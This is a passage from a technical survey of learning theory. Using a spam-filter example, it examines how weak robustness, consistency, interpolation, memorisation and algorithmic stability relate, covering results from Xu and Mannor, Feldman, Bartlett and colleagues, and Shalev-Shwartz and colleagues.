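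The survey by Jakubovitz and colleagues defines pseudo-robustness and weak robustness separately, and its formal theorem correctly refers to weak robustness, but the surrounding text confuses the two. This makes the theorem look stronger than it is, because pseudo-robustness requires similar losses on whole cells of examples, while weak robustness compares only average losses. The survey also expands Xu and Mannor's "a.s. weakly robust" as "asymptotically weakly robust", but "a.s." stands for "almost surely" and means that the property holds for almost every training sequence.

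## Accurate learners that fit noise or memorise examples

Weak robustness is necessary for generalisation, but a user mainly wants low risk. Xu and Mannor left open whether robustness is also necessary for consistency, "at least for algorithms that asymptotically minimize the empirical error". Robustness is not necessary for consistency, even for those algorithms.

Suppose some labels are wrong at random, so that the Bayes risk R* is above zero, and no two emails have the same measurements. An interpolating learner, which fits its training data perfectly, has an empirical risk of zero at every sample size. Its risk can't be lower than R*, so

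R(hₙ) − Rₙ(hₙ) ≥ R* for every n.

The gap does not shrink to zero, so the learner does not generalise and, by Theorem 18, is not weakly robust. Yet some interpolating learners are consistent. The negative answer is a deduction from Theorem 18 and published proofs of consistency, not a theorem from the literature.

The quickest example is any consistent learner, modified to give each training email its recorded label. The training error falls to zero, but the risk stays the same because no email recurs. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this kind of change can make any algorithm fit its data without affecting its accuracy.

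If a learner is consistent within the class H and its empirical risk approaches the minimum over H, the gap between its risk and its empirical risk tends to the difference between the lowest risk and the lowest empirical risk in H. That difference vanishes when H has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, so the learner is then weakly robust, but it does not vanish when H is rich enough to fit noise.

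### The nearest-neighbour rule

Some interpolating learners need no override. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new email the label of the most similar training email. It fits its training data perfectly, because each training email is its own closest match.

Suppose 10 per cent of all emails, in training and in use, carry the wrong label at random. The best predictor errs only on those emails, so the Bayes risk is 10 per cent. In a large sample, a new email and its nearest neighbour almost always have the same true label. The nearest-neighbour rule then errs if exactly one of the two recorded labels is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. As the sample grows, the risk approaches 18 per cent, although the training error stays at zero. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that this limit is never more than twice the Bayes risk (recounted in Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov,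 2018, *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*).

Accuracy and robustness both improve if the three nearest emails vote. The risk falls to about 12.2 per cent and the training error rises to 9 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 18 points to about 3. If the number of voters grows with the sample at a suitable rate, the rule becomes consistent, but it no longer interpolates.

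### A consistent interpolating learner

A different way of weighting neighbours achieves both. Let y be 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail. The Nadaraya–Watson estimate, which Nadaraya and Watson introduced independently in 1964, is a weighted average of the training labels:

fₙ(x) = Σ yᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

The kernel K weights each training email by its distance from x, and the bandwidth h sets how far from x the average extends. The estimate fₙ(x) approximates f(x), the probability that an email with measurements x is spam. The filter labels the email spam if fₙ(x) is above 1/2.

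With most kernels, the estimate smooths over noisy labels. Belkin and colleagues instead use the *singular* kernel K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) for ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and zero beyond. As x approaches a training email, that email's weight grows without limit and fₙ(x) approaches its label, so the estimate interpolates for any h. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved in 1998 that a version with a = d, the number of measurements, is consistent, but they gave no rate of convergence. This version is known as the Hilbert kernel estimate.

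Belkin and colleagues supplied one for a < d/2. They assume that the noise has bounded variance, that the density of x is bounded above and away from zero, and that f has smoothness β, which for β ≤ 1 means that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β. With h = n^(−1/(2β+d)),

E[(fₙ(x) − f(x))²] ≤ C·n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

This is the best rate that any method can achieve for functions of that smoothness. The proof splits the error into two parts:

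- *Noise.* About n·hᵈ training emails lie within h of x, and averaging their noise leaves a squared error of order 1/(n·hᵈ). The singularity matters only here. The argument requires the integral of K² to be finite, which holds exactly when a < d/2.
- *Bias.* The average includes emails at a distance of up to h, where f may differ by L·h^β. This contributes at most L²h^(2β).

The chosen h balances the two. The resulting filter's risk exceeds the Bayes risk by at most 2E|fₙ(x) − f(x)|, which also tends to zero. With 10 per cent label noise, the filter's training error is therefore always zero and its risk tends to 10 per cent.

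A calculation shows how the influence of a wrong label shrinks. Suppose every email is really spam, 10 per cent are labelled "wanted", and each has a single measurement x, uniform between 0 and 1. Let a = 0.4 and h = n^(−1/3). With 1,000 training emails, h is 0.1 and about 200 of them lie within h of a new email. Their weights average 1/(1 − a) ≈ 1.67 and add up to about 333, of which 90 per cent counts towards "spam" and 10 per cent towards "wanted". One more mislabelled email would reverse the answer only if its weight exceeded 0.8 × 333 ≈ 267. Its weight at a distance r is (r/h)^(−0.4), so r must be below about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

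The 100 mislabelled emails reverse the answer on about two in 100,000 new emails. With a million training emails, the 100,000 mislabelled ones reverse it on about two in 100 million. The one-nearest-neighbour rule instead gives each new email the label of the closest training email, so the mislabelled ones determine the answer on about 10 per cent of new mail at every sample size.

*Deep learning* (2021) describes the singular-kernel estimate as a smooth estimate with small "spikes" at the data points. A random new email almost never lands on a spike, although an adversary might aim for one. Every training email sits on a spike, so the estimate's accuracy on training emails is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. *Fit without fear* (2021) uses noisy data on a straight line to illustrate that such an interpolating estimate is far from optimal at most of its training points.

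Interpolation does not guarantee consistency. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) lists several proofs that interpolating kernel methods other than Nadaraya-Watson are inconsistent in any fixed dimension.

### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Linear regression can also fit noise harmlessly if there are many more weights than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest, called the *minimum-norm interpolator*. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent, the standard training method, converges to this solution when all weights start at zero.

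Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when its risk approaches that of the best linear predictor, v*. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in y, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features, after rotating the axes so that the features are uncorrelated. Two *effective ranks* measure how many directions remain after the k largest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}

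R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k with r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise raises the expected squared error by

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

With λ₁ scaled to 1, Bartlett and colleagues call the overfitting *benign* if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. The first limit keeps the estimate of v* accurate, and the other two keep the error caused by the noise small.

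For example, with 10,000 training examples, ten features of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.0001, r₀ = 110 and, if b is at most 100, k* = 10 and R_{k*} = 1,000,000. The three ratios are 0.011, 0.001 and 0.01. The learner fits the noise mainly through the million weak features. On a training example, their contributions add up to that example's noise, because training sets the weights to make them do so. On a new example, the same features take unrelated values and their contributions nearly cancel. With only 10,000 features of equal variance, the learner has no large set of extra weak features to spread the noise across, and the error caused by the noise doesn't shrink.

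The conditions for benign overfitting are narrow when the number of features is infinite and their variances are fixed. If the variances are λ_k = k^(−α)·ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting is much more common when the number of features is finite but grows faster than the sample. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their assumptions, which include independent underlying components, don't hold for neural networks. For interpolators that minimise other norms, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* finds that whether overfitting is benign can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

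The minimum-norm interpolator is not weakly robust. This follows from the definition, because its training error is zero while its average squared error on a large test sample is almost certain to be close to σ² or higher. Theorem 18 does not apply directly, because squared error has no upper limit.

Yet this learner also solves the robust regression problem with a single limit c for the whole table of features. That problem minimises ‖y − Xv‖₂ + c‖v‖₂. For small enough c, any departure from a perfect fit raises the first term by more than it lowers the second, so the solution is the shortest vector that fits perfectly. A learner can therefore optimise against a worst case and still lack weak robustness.

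### When rare cases make memorising necessary

These results show that not every accurate learner is weakly robust, but they don't rule out that some weakly robust learner succeeds wherever success is possible. Feldman and Zhang (2020) observe in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard learners that do not interpolate are also optimal under the same conditions. The results therefore don't explain why image classifiers often fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training labels when their test accuracy is far lower. Feldman argues that on some data a learner has to memorise to be as accurate as possible.

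Suppose each sender is equally likely to send only spam or only wanted mail, and one sender's type gives no information about another's. The filter is trained on n = 10,000 emails. Half of all mail comes from 5,000 newsletters, each with a share of 1/n, and the other half from 50 million one-off senders, each with a share of 1/n². About 1,839 newsletters and 5,000 one-off senders appear exactly once in the sample, for a total of about 6,839 senders.

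Memorising a one-off sender's label is almost worthless, but memorising a newsletter's label helps with its future issues. It's impossible to tell from a single email which kind of sender it came from, so the best strategy is to memorise every sender's label. A filter that does this has zero training error and misclassifies about 34 per cent of new mail, because it must guess for senders it hasn't seen. If it also guesses for senders that occur only once in the training data, its training error rises to about 34 per cent and its error on new mail to about 43 per cent. This narrows the gap between the two errors from 34 points to 9, but makes the filter less accurate.

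Feldman's general model has N points, each with a frequency drawn at random from a list and normalised. If an algorithm mislabels m of the points that occur exactly once in the sample, its expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁·m, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)]/E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the random frequency of a point. This ratio is the expected frequency of a point that occurs exactly once. A wrong answer on a point costs exactly that point's frequency, and the labels carry no information about frequencies, so the bound follows by adding up the expected costs.

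In a Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, guessing on the examples that occur once adds substantial error. For N = n = 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17 per cent of the examples occur once. With two labels, guessing on those examples raises the error 4 percentage points above the optimum of 8.5 per cent. If no frequencies are near 1/n, the added error is negligible, however many examples occur once.

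The argument also holds for noisy labels if the recorded label of a rare example is still the most likely to be right. If noise flips 10 per cent of binary labels, the recorded label is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, so not fitting it raises the expected error by (0.9 − 0.1)·τ₁ = 0.8·τ₁. Memorising a mislabelled email is unnecessary and can do harm when the sample contains many other emails from the same sender. Under Feldman's theorem, an accurate learner therefore has to fit rare examples but doesn't have to fit every example in the sample.

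When measurements are continuous, a prediction at a single point no longer affects the risk, so the theorem needs another assumption. Feldman replaces points with *subpopulations*, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, and assumes that the learner tends to give a training example the same answer as the rest of its subpopulation. This assumption holds for nearest-neighbour rules when the subpopulations are well separated, and for some linear classifiers in high dimensions.

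The result also concerns samples that are small relative to the variety of the data. If the list of senders is fixed and the sample keeps growing, every sender eventually occurs many times and the memorising filter's gap tends to zero. Feldman's argument is therefore consistent with the existence of a weakly robust learner in the limit. It shows that aiming for a small gap can reduce accuracy at a given sample size.

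### Evidence from trained networks

Feldman measures memorisation of a training example as the drop in the learner's probability of labelling it correctly when that example is removed from the training sample. A drop near 1 means that the learner gets the example right only because it was in the sample.

Estimating this directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, another image collection. Each network trained on a random 70 per cent of the data. For every example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Comparing the same networks also shows how much each training example improves accuracy on each test example.

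On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32 per cent. In 1,641 pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, the network memorised the training image (a value of at least 0.25) and that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had so large an effect. In most cases the two images were visibly similar.

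The pairs are the more specific evidence, because Feldman's theory predicts that single examples matter for their own subpopulation. The 0.8-point difference is harder to interpret, because removing an image also removes whatever a network could have learned from it without memorising its label.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks (2026)* describes a more direct test, which leaves the data unchanged and uses a strong penalty during training to suppress memorisation. With this penalty, a network trained on a version of ImageNet with deliberately few examples of some classes failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose. This fits the prediction that memorising matters most for rare cases, although such a strong penalty may also suppress other kinds of learning.

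Later theory has extended the argument beyond labels. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities (2025)* shows that when data come from many clusters of unknown frequency, any nearly optimal learner must retain roughly the sum of the information about its sample that each cluster requires on its own. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds (2026)* adds that more data can gradually reduce this requirement, and cites work that warns against overgeneralising the claim that memorisation is necessary. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition (2025)* proposes that memorising rare features may also help a network handle new combinations of them.

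*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail (2025)*, a survey, calls the relevance of these models to more typical datasets unclear. Memorising also does not guarantee accuracy. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks (2024)* derives a minimum sample size below which networks that fit all their data have no guarantee of generalising.

### Performance on held-out data

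A defender of Xu's claim can reply that all these learners still perform predictably on new data. If the user of the one-nearest-neighbour filter sets aside 10,000 labelled emails before training, then by Hoeffding's inequality the filter's error on those emails will be within 2 percentage points of the true risk with probability above 99.9 per cent. The user will therefore measure an error close to 18 per cent, so only the training error is misleading.

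The reply is correct, but it weakens the necessity claim, because a learner can then lack weak robustness and still be accurate and predictable. If the definition used the loss on held-out data instead of the training loss, these learners would count as weakly robust. But so would every other learner, by the law of large numbers, including one that guesses by tossing a coin.

A memorising learner can also become weakly robust without a change in accuracy. If the measurements have a density, its designer can again override its answers on the training emails. Making all of those answers wrong satisfies the one-sided definition of generalisation. To satisfy the two-sided definition, the designer would estimate the risk from held-out data and make that share of the answers wrong. For such data, some weakly robust learner therefore succeeds whenever any learner does, but we can't infer from this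 how the successful learner treats new emails.

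## Stability when one training example changes

*Stability* compares two predictors that the same algorithm learns from samples differing in a single example, whereas weak robustness compares the losses of one predictor on two samples. If removing one email from a training set of 10,000 changes how a spam filter classifies that email, the filter's success on it during training is weak evidence of how it will handle new mail.

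Xu and Mannor describe stability and algorithmic robustness as intuitively similar but different, and a learner can have either one without the other. Suppose a learner counts the spam in its training sample and returns "everything is spam" if the number is odd and "nothing is spam" if it is even. Each filter has one loss value for all spam and one for all wanted mail, so with one cell per label the learner is (2, 0)-robust. Yet changing a single training label reverses every answer. The binary-digit learner is stable but not robust if it always uses the 20th digit of x. It is perfectly stable because it ignores its data, but a tiny change in x reverses its answer.

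### Removing and replacing examples

Let s₋ᵢ be the training sample s without its i-th example, and let s⁽ⁱ⁾ be s with sᵢ replaced by another example sᵢ′. This section uses four definitions, each of which requires its bound to tend to zero as n grows.

- *Uniform stability:* |l(A(s), z) − l(A(s₋ᵢ), z)| ≤ βₙ for every sample s, every i and every example z.
- *Leave-one-out stability:* (1/n) Σ E|l(A(s₋ᵢ), sᵢ) − l(A(s), sᵢ)| ≤ ε(n).
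- *Uniform replace-one stability:* (1/n) Σ |l(A(s⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − l(A(s), z)| ≤ ε(n) for every sample s, all replacements and every example z.
- *Average replace-one stability:* |(1/n) Σ E[l(A(s⁽ⁱ⁾), sᵢ′) − l(A(s), sᵢ′)]| ≤ ε(n), where the replacements are new draws from μ.

Uniform stability, which Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced in 2002, is the strictest condition because it limits how much any single example can influence any prediction. Uniform replace-one stability averages this influence over the examples, so a few can still have a large influence. Average replace-one stability is the weakest of the replacement conditions because increases and decreases in the loss can cancel out.

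### From uniform stability to a bound

Let G(s) = R(A(s)) − Rₙ(A(s)) be the gap between risk and empirical risk. The training example sᵢ and its replacement sᵢ′ come from the same distribution, so exchanging their roles leaves every expectation unchanged. The expected loss on a training example, E[l(A(s), sᵢ)], therefore equals E[l(A(s⁽ⁱ⁾), sᵢ′)], and

E[G(s)] = (1/n) Σ E[l(A(s), sᵢ′) − l(A(s⁽ⁱ⁾), sᵢ′)].

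Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so under uniform stability each term is at most 2βₙ, and therefore so is the expected gap.

It remains to show that the gap is rarely much larger than its expectation. Replacing one training example changes the risk by at most 2βₙ and the empirical risk by at most 2βₙ + M/n, where M is the highest possible loss. By McDiarmid's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

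R(A(s)) ≤ Rₙ(A(s)) + 2βₙ + (4nβₙ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Xu quotes this bound in his thesis, together with Bousquet and Elisseeff's result for support vector machines. If the algorithm minimises the average hinge loss plus λ times the squared norm of the classifier, and the kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ κ², then βₙ ≤ κ²/(2λn). With κ = 1, λ = 0.5 and 10,000 training emails, βₙ is at most 0.0001 and the hinge loss cannot exceed about 2.4, so the gap is at most 0.08 with 95 per cent probability.

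The bound shrinks only if βₙ falls faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 emails and βₙ = 1/√n = 0.01, it allows a gap of 4.9 between losses that are at most 1. Later proofs by Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák, and by Bousquet and colleagues, reduced the bound to the order of βₙ + M/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved a lower bound of the same order. Uniform stability alone therefore cannot guarantee a much smaller gap, although particular stable algorithms may have one.

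### Average stability and generalisation

The formula for E[G(s)] holds for every learner, stable or not, and apart from sign, its right side is the quantity that defines average replace-one stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a learner's expected gap vanishes if and only if the learner has this stability, with the same rate for both. For example, the lookup table that memorises its training emails misses all new spam, which is half of new mail, but makes no error on an email once it is in the training sample. The average change in error is therefore 1/2, which is also the gap between the table's risk and its training error.

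Like weak robustness, this condition is close to a restatement of generalisation, because the proof only swaps the names of two random examples. It is slightly weaker than generalisation, since positive gaps on some samples can cancel negative gaps on others and make the expected gap zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the learner's empirical risk approaches the minimum over H, so such a learner generalises exactly when it has average replace-one stability.

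Removing an example works differently from replacing one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recount that Bousquet and Elisseeff tried to show that leave-one-out stability implies generalisation, but Sayan Mukherjee, Partha Niyogi, Tomaso Poggio and Ryan Rifkin found a counterexample. The following learner is also leave-one-out stable but fails to generalise. Suppose every email is spam and no email recurs. If the number of training emails is even, the learner labels those emails "spam" and all others "wanted". If the number is odd, it swaps the two labels.

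With 100 training emails, the learner is right about each of them. Removing one leaves 99, and the learner then labels every email outside those 99 "spam", so it is still right about the removed email. With 99 training emails, it is wrong about each one, and it is still wrong about an email after that email is removed. The learner therefore has perfect leave-one-out stability. Yet its risk and empirical risk always differ by 1, because it is right about its training emails exactly when it is wrong about all others.

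This problem does not arise for empirical risk minimisation. In 2006, Mukherjee and his co-authors argued that in supervised classification and regression, empirical risk minimisation is consistent at a single rate across all distributions if and only if it has leave-one-out stability on all distributions. Their proof that stability is necessary relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over all predictors in H tends to zero. In classification and regression, every learnable problem has this property, and it makes empirical risk minimisation stable. But a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension already characterised the learnable problems in classification, so stability gave another way to characterise the same problems.

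### A learnable problem without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a broader setting, introduced by Vapnik, in which h and z may be any objects and l(h, z) any bounded loss. This setting includes clustering and density estimation as well as prediction. In it, a problem can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails.

In their example, the learner looks for the centre of a cloud of points when some coordinates are missing. Each training example consists of a point x with infinitely many coordinates and a list α that gives each coordinate a weight of 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is missing. The candidate h is a point at a distance of at most 1 from the origin. Its loss is its distance from x, counting only the visible coordinates:

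l(h, (x, α)) = √(Σ αⱼ²(hⱼ − xⱼ)²).

Suppose x is always the origin and each coordinate is visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The best candidate is the origin, with risk 0. Any given coordinate is hidden in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate j is almost certainly hidden in all of them. The candidate eⱼ, which is 1 in that coordinate and 0 in all others, then has an empirical risk of 0. Its true risk is 1/2, because coordinate j is visible in half of all new examples.

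An empirical risk minimiser may therefore return eⱼ, however large the sample is. The difficulty can also arise with finitely many coordinates. With 20 examples and about a million coordinates, the probability that at least one coordinate is missing from every example is about 0.63. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also add a small term to the loss that makes the empirical minimiser unique. That minimiser has a risk of at least 0.5, while the best risk is at most 0.01.

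Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² to the average loss solves the problem. In the example, the penalty on eⱼ is λ/2 and the penalty on the origin is zero, so the learner returns the origin. The general proof uses stability. Let h minimise the penalised average on the original sample and h′ the one on a sample with one example replaced, and suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between candidates. Because h′ is the minimiser after the replacement, its disadvantage on the original sample can come only from the two exchanged examples, and is at most (2L/n)‖h′ − h‖. The penalty curves upwards, so this disadvantage is also at least (λ/2)‖h′ − h‖². Together these give

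‖h′ − h‖ ≤ 4L/(λn),

and the loss on any example changes by at most 4L²/(λn).

A larger λ makes the learner more stable but pulls its choice towards the origin. If λ is on the order of 1/√n, both the instability and the pull vanish as n grows. If L = 1, the candidates lie within 1 of the origin and λ has the recommended value, then the excess risk with a million examples is at most about 0.018 with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds for any convex loss of this kind and any number of coordinates.

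The usual explanation of such a penalty, that it limits the richness of the class, fails here because candidates of length at most r still include r·eⱼ, whose risk exceeds its empirical risk by r/2. A fixed limit r would also have to suit all distributions, but r has to shrink to zero if x is always the origin and approach 1 if x is always the point e₁. A penalty adapts to both cases because the data can outweigh it.

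### Learnability and the existence of a stable learner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues generalise from this example. Their main theorem is that a problem is learnable if and only if some learner has uniform replace-one stability and an expected empirical risk that approaches the minimum over H at a single rate for all distributions. An earlier version of the theorem, in their 2009 paper, used an averaged form of leave-one-out stability.

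These properties are sufficient for the same reason that generalisation and near-minimal training error together imply consistency. Stability keeps the expected risk close to the expected empirical risk, so the excess risk is at most the sum of the rates for stability and near-minimal training error.

To prove that stability is necessary, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take any learner A that solves the problem and build a new learner that trains A on only √n of the n examples. With a million examples, the new learner uses 1,000, and replacing any of the others has no effect. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average change in loss over all replacements is at most 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. The new learner is still consistent, with the excess risk that A has at a sample size of √n. It also generalises, because the ignored examples make up nearly all of the sample and serve as a test set.

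This proof gives little support for stability as a design principle. The stable learner is the original learner with most of its data withheld, so it is usually less accurate for the same sample size. For instance, if A's excess risk falls as 1/√n, the stable version's falls only as n^(−1/4), from 0.1 at 10,000 examples to about 0.03 at a million.

The remaining step is to show that the new learner's empirical risk approaches the minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the training sample as a distribution and imagine training A on a few examples drawn at random from it. Since A succeeds on every distribution, the resulting predictor has nearly the lowest empirical risk on the whole sample. These examples are also draws from μ, so the same predictor has nearly the best risk under μ. The lowest empirical risk must therefore be close to the best risk, and a consistent learner that generalises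 must have empirical risk close to both.

The artificial distribution changes with every sample, so this step needs a rate that holds for all distributions at once. Xu and Mannor considered this requirement too strong because no algorithm meets it for the class of all measurable predictors.

The objection limits the theorem less than it may seem, because the argument about training on √n examples works for each distribution separately. If a learner is consistent on a distribution, however slowly it converges, the version trained on only √n examples is also consistent there, and it is stable. For bounded losses and independent examples, this version generalises for almost every training sequence, so it is weakly robust. Only near-minimal empirical risk requires the uniform rate. If the learner can choose any measurable predictor and the labels are noisy, that property would harm stability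 anyway, since the minimum empirical risk is zero when no input recurs.

Stability is therefore necessary in the weaker sense that wherever any learner succeeds, some stable learner does too. A successful learner need not itself be stable, as an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows. The task is to choose a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if the next number is on the list and 0 otherwise. The empty list is best. Their learner returns the empty list if its training sample contains a repeated number, and otherwise returns the sample itself.

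If the distribution is continuous, the sample has no repeats and the learner lists every number in it. The list's empirical risk is 1, but its risk is 0 because no listed number will occur again. If the distribution is discrete and a large sample has no repeats, most of the probability must lie on numbers not yet drawn, so the list's risk is low. The learner therefore succeeds on every distribution at a uniform rate. Yet adding a number to the training sample raises the loss on that number from 0 to 1, so the learner lacks even average replace-one stability.

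Such examples can't occur in classification if the learner must choose from a class H with finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Uniform convergence then makes every learner generalise, including those that choose inaccurate classifiers. They all have average replace-one stability, so this condition can't separate accurate learners from inaccurate ones.

### When success rules out stronger stability

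A successful learner cannot always be uniformly stable. Suppose a spam filter cannot read the text of an email, so the learner can choose only between "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam". Choosing the majority label solves this problem. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, adapting an example by Samuel Kutin and Partha Niyogi, show that no consistent deterministic learner here is uniformly stable, even if only the loss on the removed email counts. That loss is either 0 or 1, so once the permitted change is below 1, removing an email must not change the learner's choice. Any sample can be turned into any other by adding and removing emails one at a time, so the learner must always return the same filter.

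The majority rule has leave-one-out stability because one email can change the result only when the vote is nearly tied. If half of all mail is spam, the probability of an exact tie among 10,000 emails is about 0.8 per cent. But a learner that only approximately minimises its empirical risk can be consistent without even leave-one-out stability. Suppose the learner follows the majority unless between 49.2 and 50.8 per cent of the emails are spam, in which case it picks one filter if the number of spam emails is odd and the other if it is even. If this window narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of emails, the learner remains consistent, since the two filters are almost equally good whenever the odd–even rule applies. But if half of all mail is spam, most samples fall in the window, where removing any spam email reverses the choice.

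Both failures come from an all-or-nothing choice. A randomised learner could raise the probability of "everything is spam" gradually from 0 to 1 as the share of spam rises from 49 to 51 per cent. With 10,000 emails, that range covers 200 emails, so changing one email shifts the expected loss by at most 0.005.

Lasso is a more practical example. Xu, Mannor and Caramanis proved that an algorithm with some natural properties, such as treating all features alike, cannot be uniformly stable if it *identifies redundant features*. This means that when two columns of the data are identical, at least one of the algorithm's best solutions does not use both.

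Suppose two surveyors record the floor area of each house and agree on every house in the training set. Areas and prices are measured relative to their averages. Lasso's objective is the same whether it puts a weight of 2 on the first surveyor's column, puts 2 on the second's, or divides the weight between them. Suppose it returns (0, 2), and one house is then added with recorded areas of 0 and 5 and a price of 0. The solution (0, 2) predicts 10 for this house, but (2, 0) predicts 0 and fits the other houses equally well, so Lasso switches to (2, 0). Adding this house to the training set changes the loss on it from 10 to 0, however many other houses there are.

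Breaking the tie differently doesn't remove the instability. If Lasso first returned (2, 0), a house with areas of 5 and 0 would have the same effect, and if it returned (1, 1), the loss would fall from 5 to 0. The columns don't have to be identical either, since tiny differences between them would make the first solution unique but barely reduce the change in loss. Penalizing the squared length of the weights instead gives a uniform stability bound that falls as 1/n, but that method divides the weight between identical columns, so it doesn't identify redundant features.

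Xu and colleagues call the result a no-free-lunch theorem because a designer must choose between sparsity and uniform stability. But uniform stability depends on the worst possible sample, and it is unusual for two features to agree on every training example but one. The theorem doesn't show that Lasso is unstable on typical data or that it predicts badly. Lasso is consistent under the conditions that Xu and colleagues established, so the theorem is better evidence that successful learning doesn't require uniform stability than that Lasso is a poor method.

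Xu also reproduces another group's comparison of ordinary support vector machines with a sparse variant, to which the same theorem applies. On five data sets, with linear kernels, the error rates of the two methods differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The sparse variant used 4 to 15 per cent of the training examples to define its classifier, while the ordinary version used 10 to 72 per cent.

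*Subbagging* can make any of these algorithms stable by training it on many small random subsamples and averaging the predictions. If each subsample has k examples, the average has a uniform stability of at most (k/n)·βₖ. For Lasso, though, the average usually has more non-zero weights than any single solution, since Lasso may select different features on different subsamples.

### Thresholds, privacy and replicability

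Stricter forms of stability concern the predictor itself instead of its loss, and some learnable problems have no learner that satisfies them. The standard example is learning a threshold for a single measurement x, as before, except that x can now lie anywhere on an infinite line. This problem is still easy to learn, with a risk on the order of 1/n.

A learner is *globally stable* if, for some fixed sample size n and some η > 0, every distribution has one predictor that the learner outputs with probability at least η. No accurate learner for thresholds is globally stable. For deterministic learners on the whole numbers, the proof starts with Ramsey's theorem, which gives an infinite set of whole numbers on which the learner's prediction for a new number depends only on the order and labels of the training numbers and on how many of them are below the new number.

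Suppose the measurement is equally likely to be any of k numbers from this set, and the true threshold is in the middle of them. Any predictor with an error below 1/2 must then give different answers for some pair of neighbouring numbers a and b. The learner can output this predictor only if a or b is in its training sample, because otherwise the same training numbers lie below both a and b, and both get the same answer. The probability that the sample contains a or b is at most 2n/k. Since k can be as large as we like, no fixed η works.

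The same problem has no learner with *differential privacy*, a guarantee that limits what an outsider can infer about any one training example. It requires that for any two samples s and s′ that differ in one example, and any set Q of predictors,

P(A(s) ∈ Q) ≤ e^ε · P(A(s′) ∈ Q) + δ,

with δ much smaller than 1/n. Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved in 2019 that the sample size a private learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible thresholds increases, though extremely slowly. In 2020, Mark Bun, Livni and Moran proved a converse for classification with two labels. If there is a limit to the number of mistakes that a good learner makes when it must predict labels one at a time, the class has a globally stable learner, from which one can build a private one. Thresholds on an infinite line have no such limit, because an adversary can keep choosing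 a point between the highest known wanted email and the lowest known spam.

The size of δ determines whether the inequality guarantees privacy. A learner that trains on √n randomly chosen examples meets the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/√n, because a changed example has only a 1/√n chance of being chosen. For the same reason, changing one example changes the expected loss on any email by at most 1/√n. Thresholds therefore have an accurate randomised learner that is uniformly stable in expected loss, even though they have no accurate private learner.

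In 2022, Russell Impagliazzo, Rex Lei, Toniann Pitassi and Jessica Sorrell defined a learner as *replicable* if two runs on independent samples, using the same internal random numbers, return identical predictors with high probability. Such a learner can be made private by dividing a large sample into many blocks and running it on each block with the same random numbers. Most runs return the same predictor, and one changed example affects only one run, so a noisy vote can select that predictor without revealing the example. Thresholds on an infinite line therefore have no accurate replicable learner either. These conditions are useful when a user needs privacy or repeatable results, but accuracy doesn't require them.

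### Stability and tight bounds

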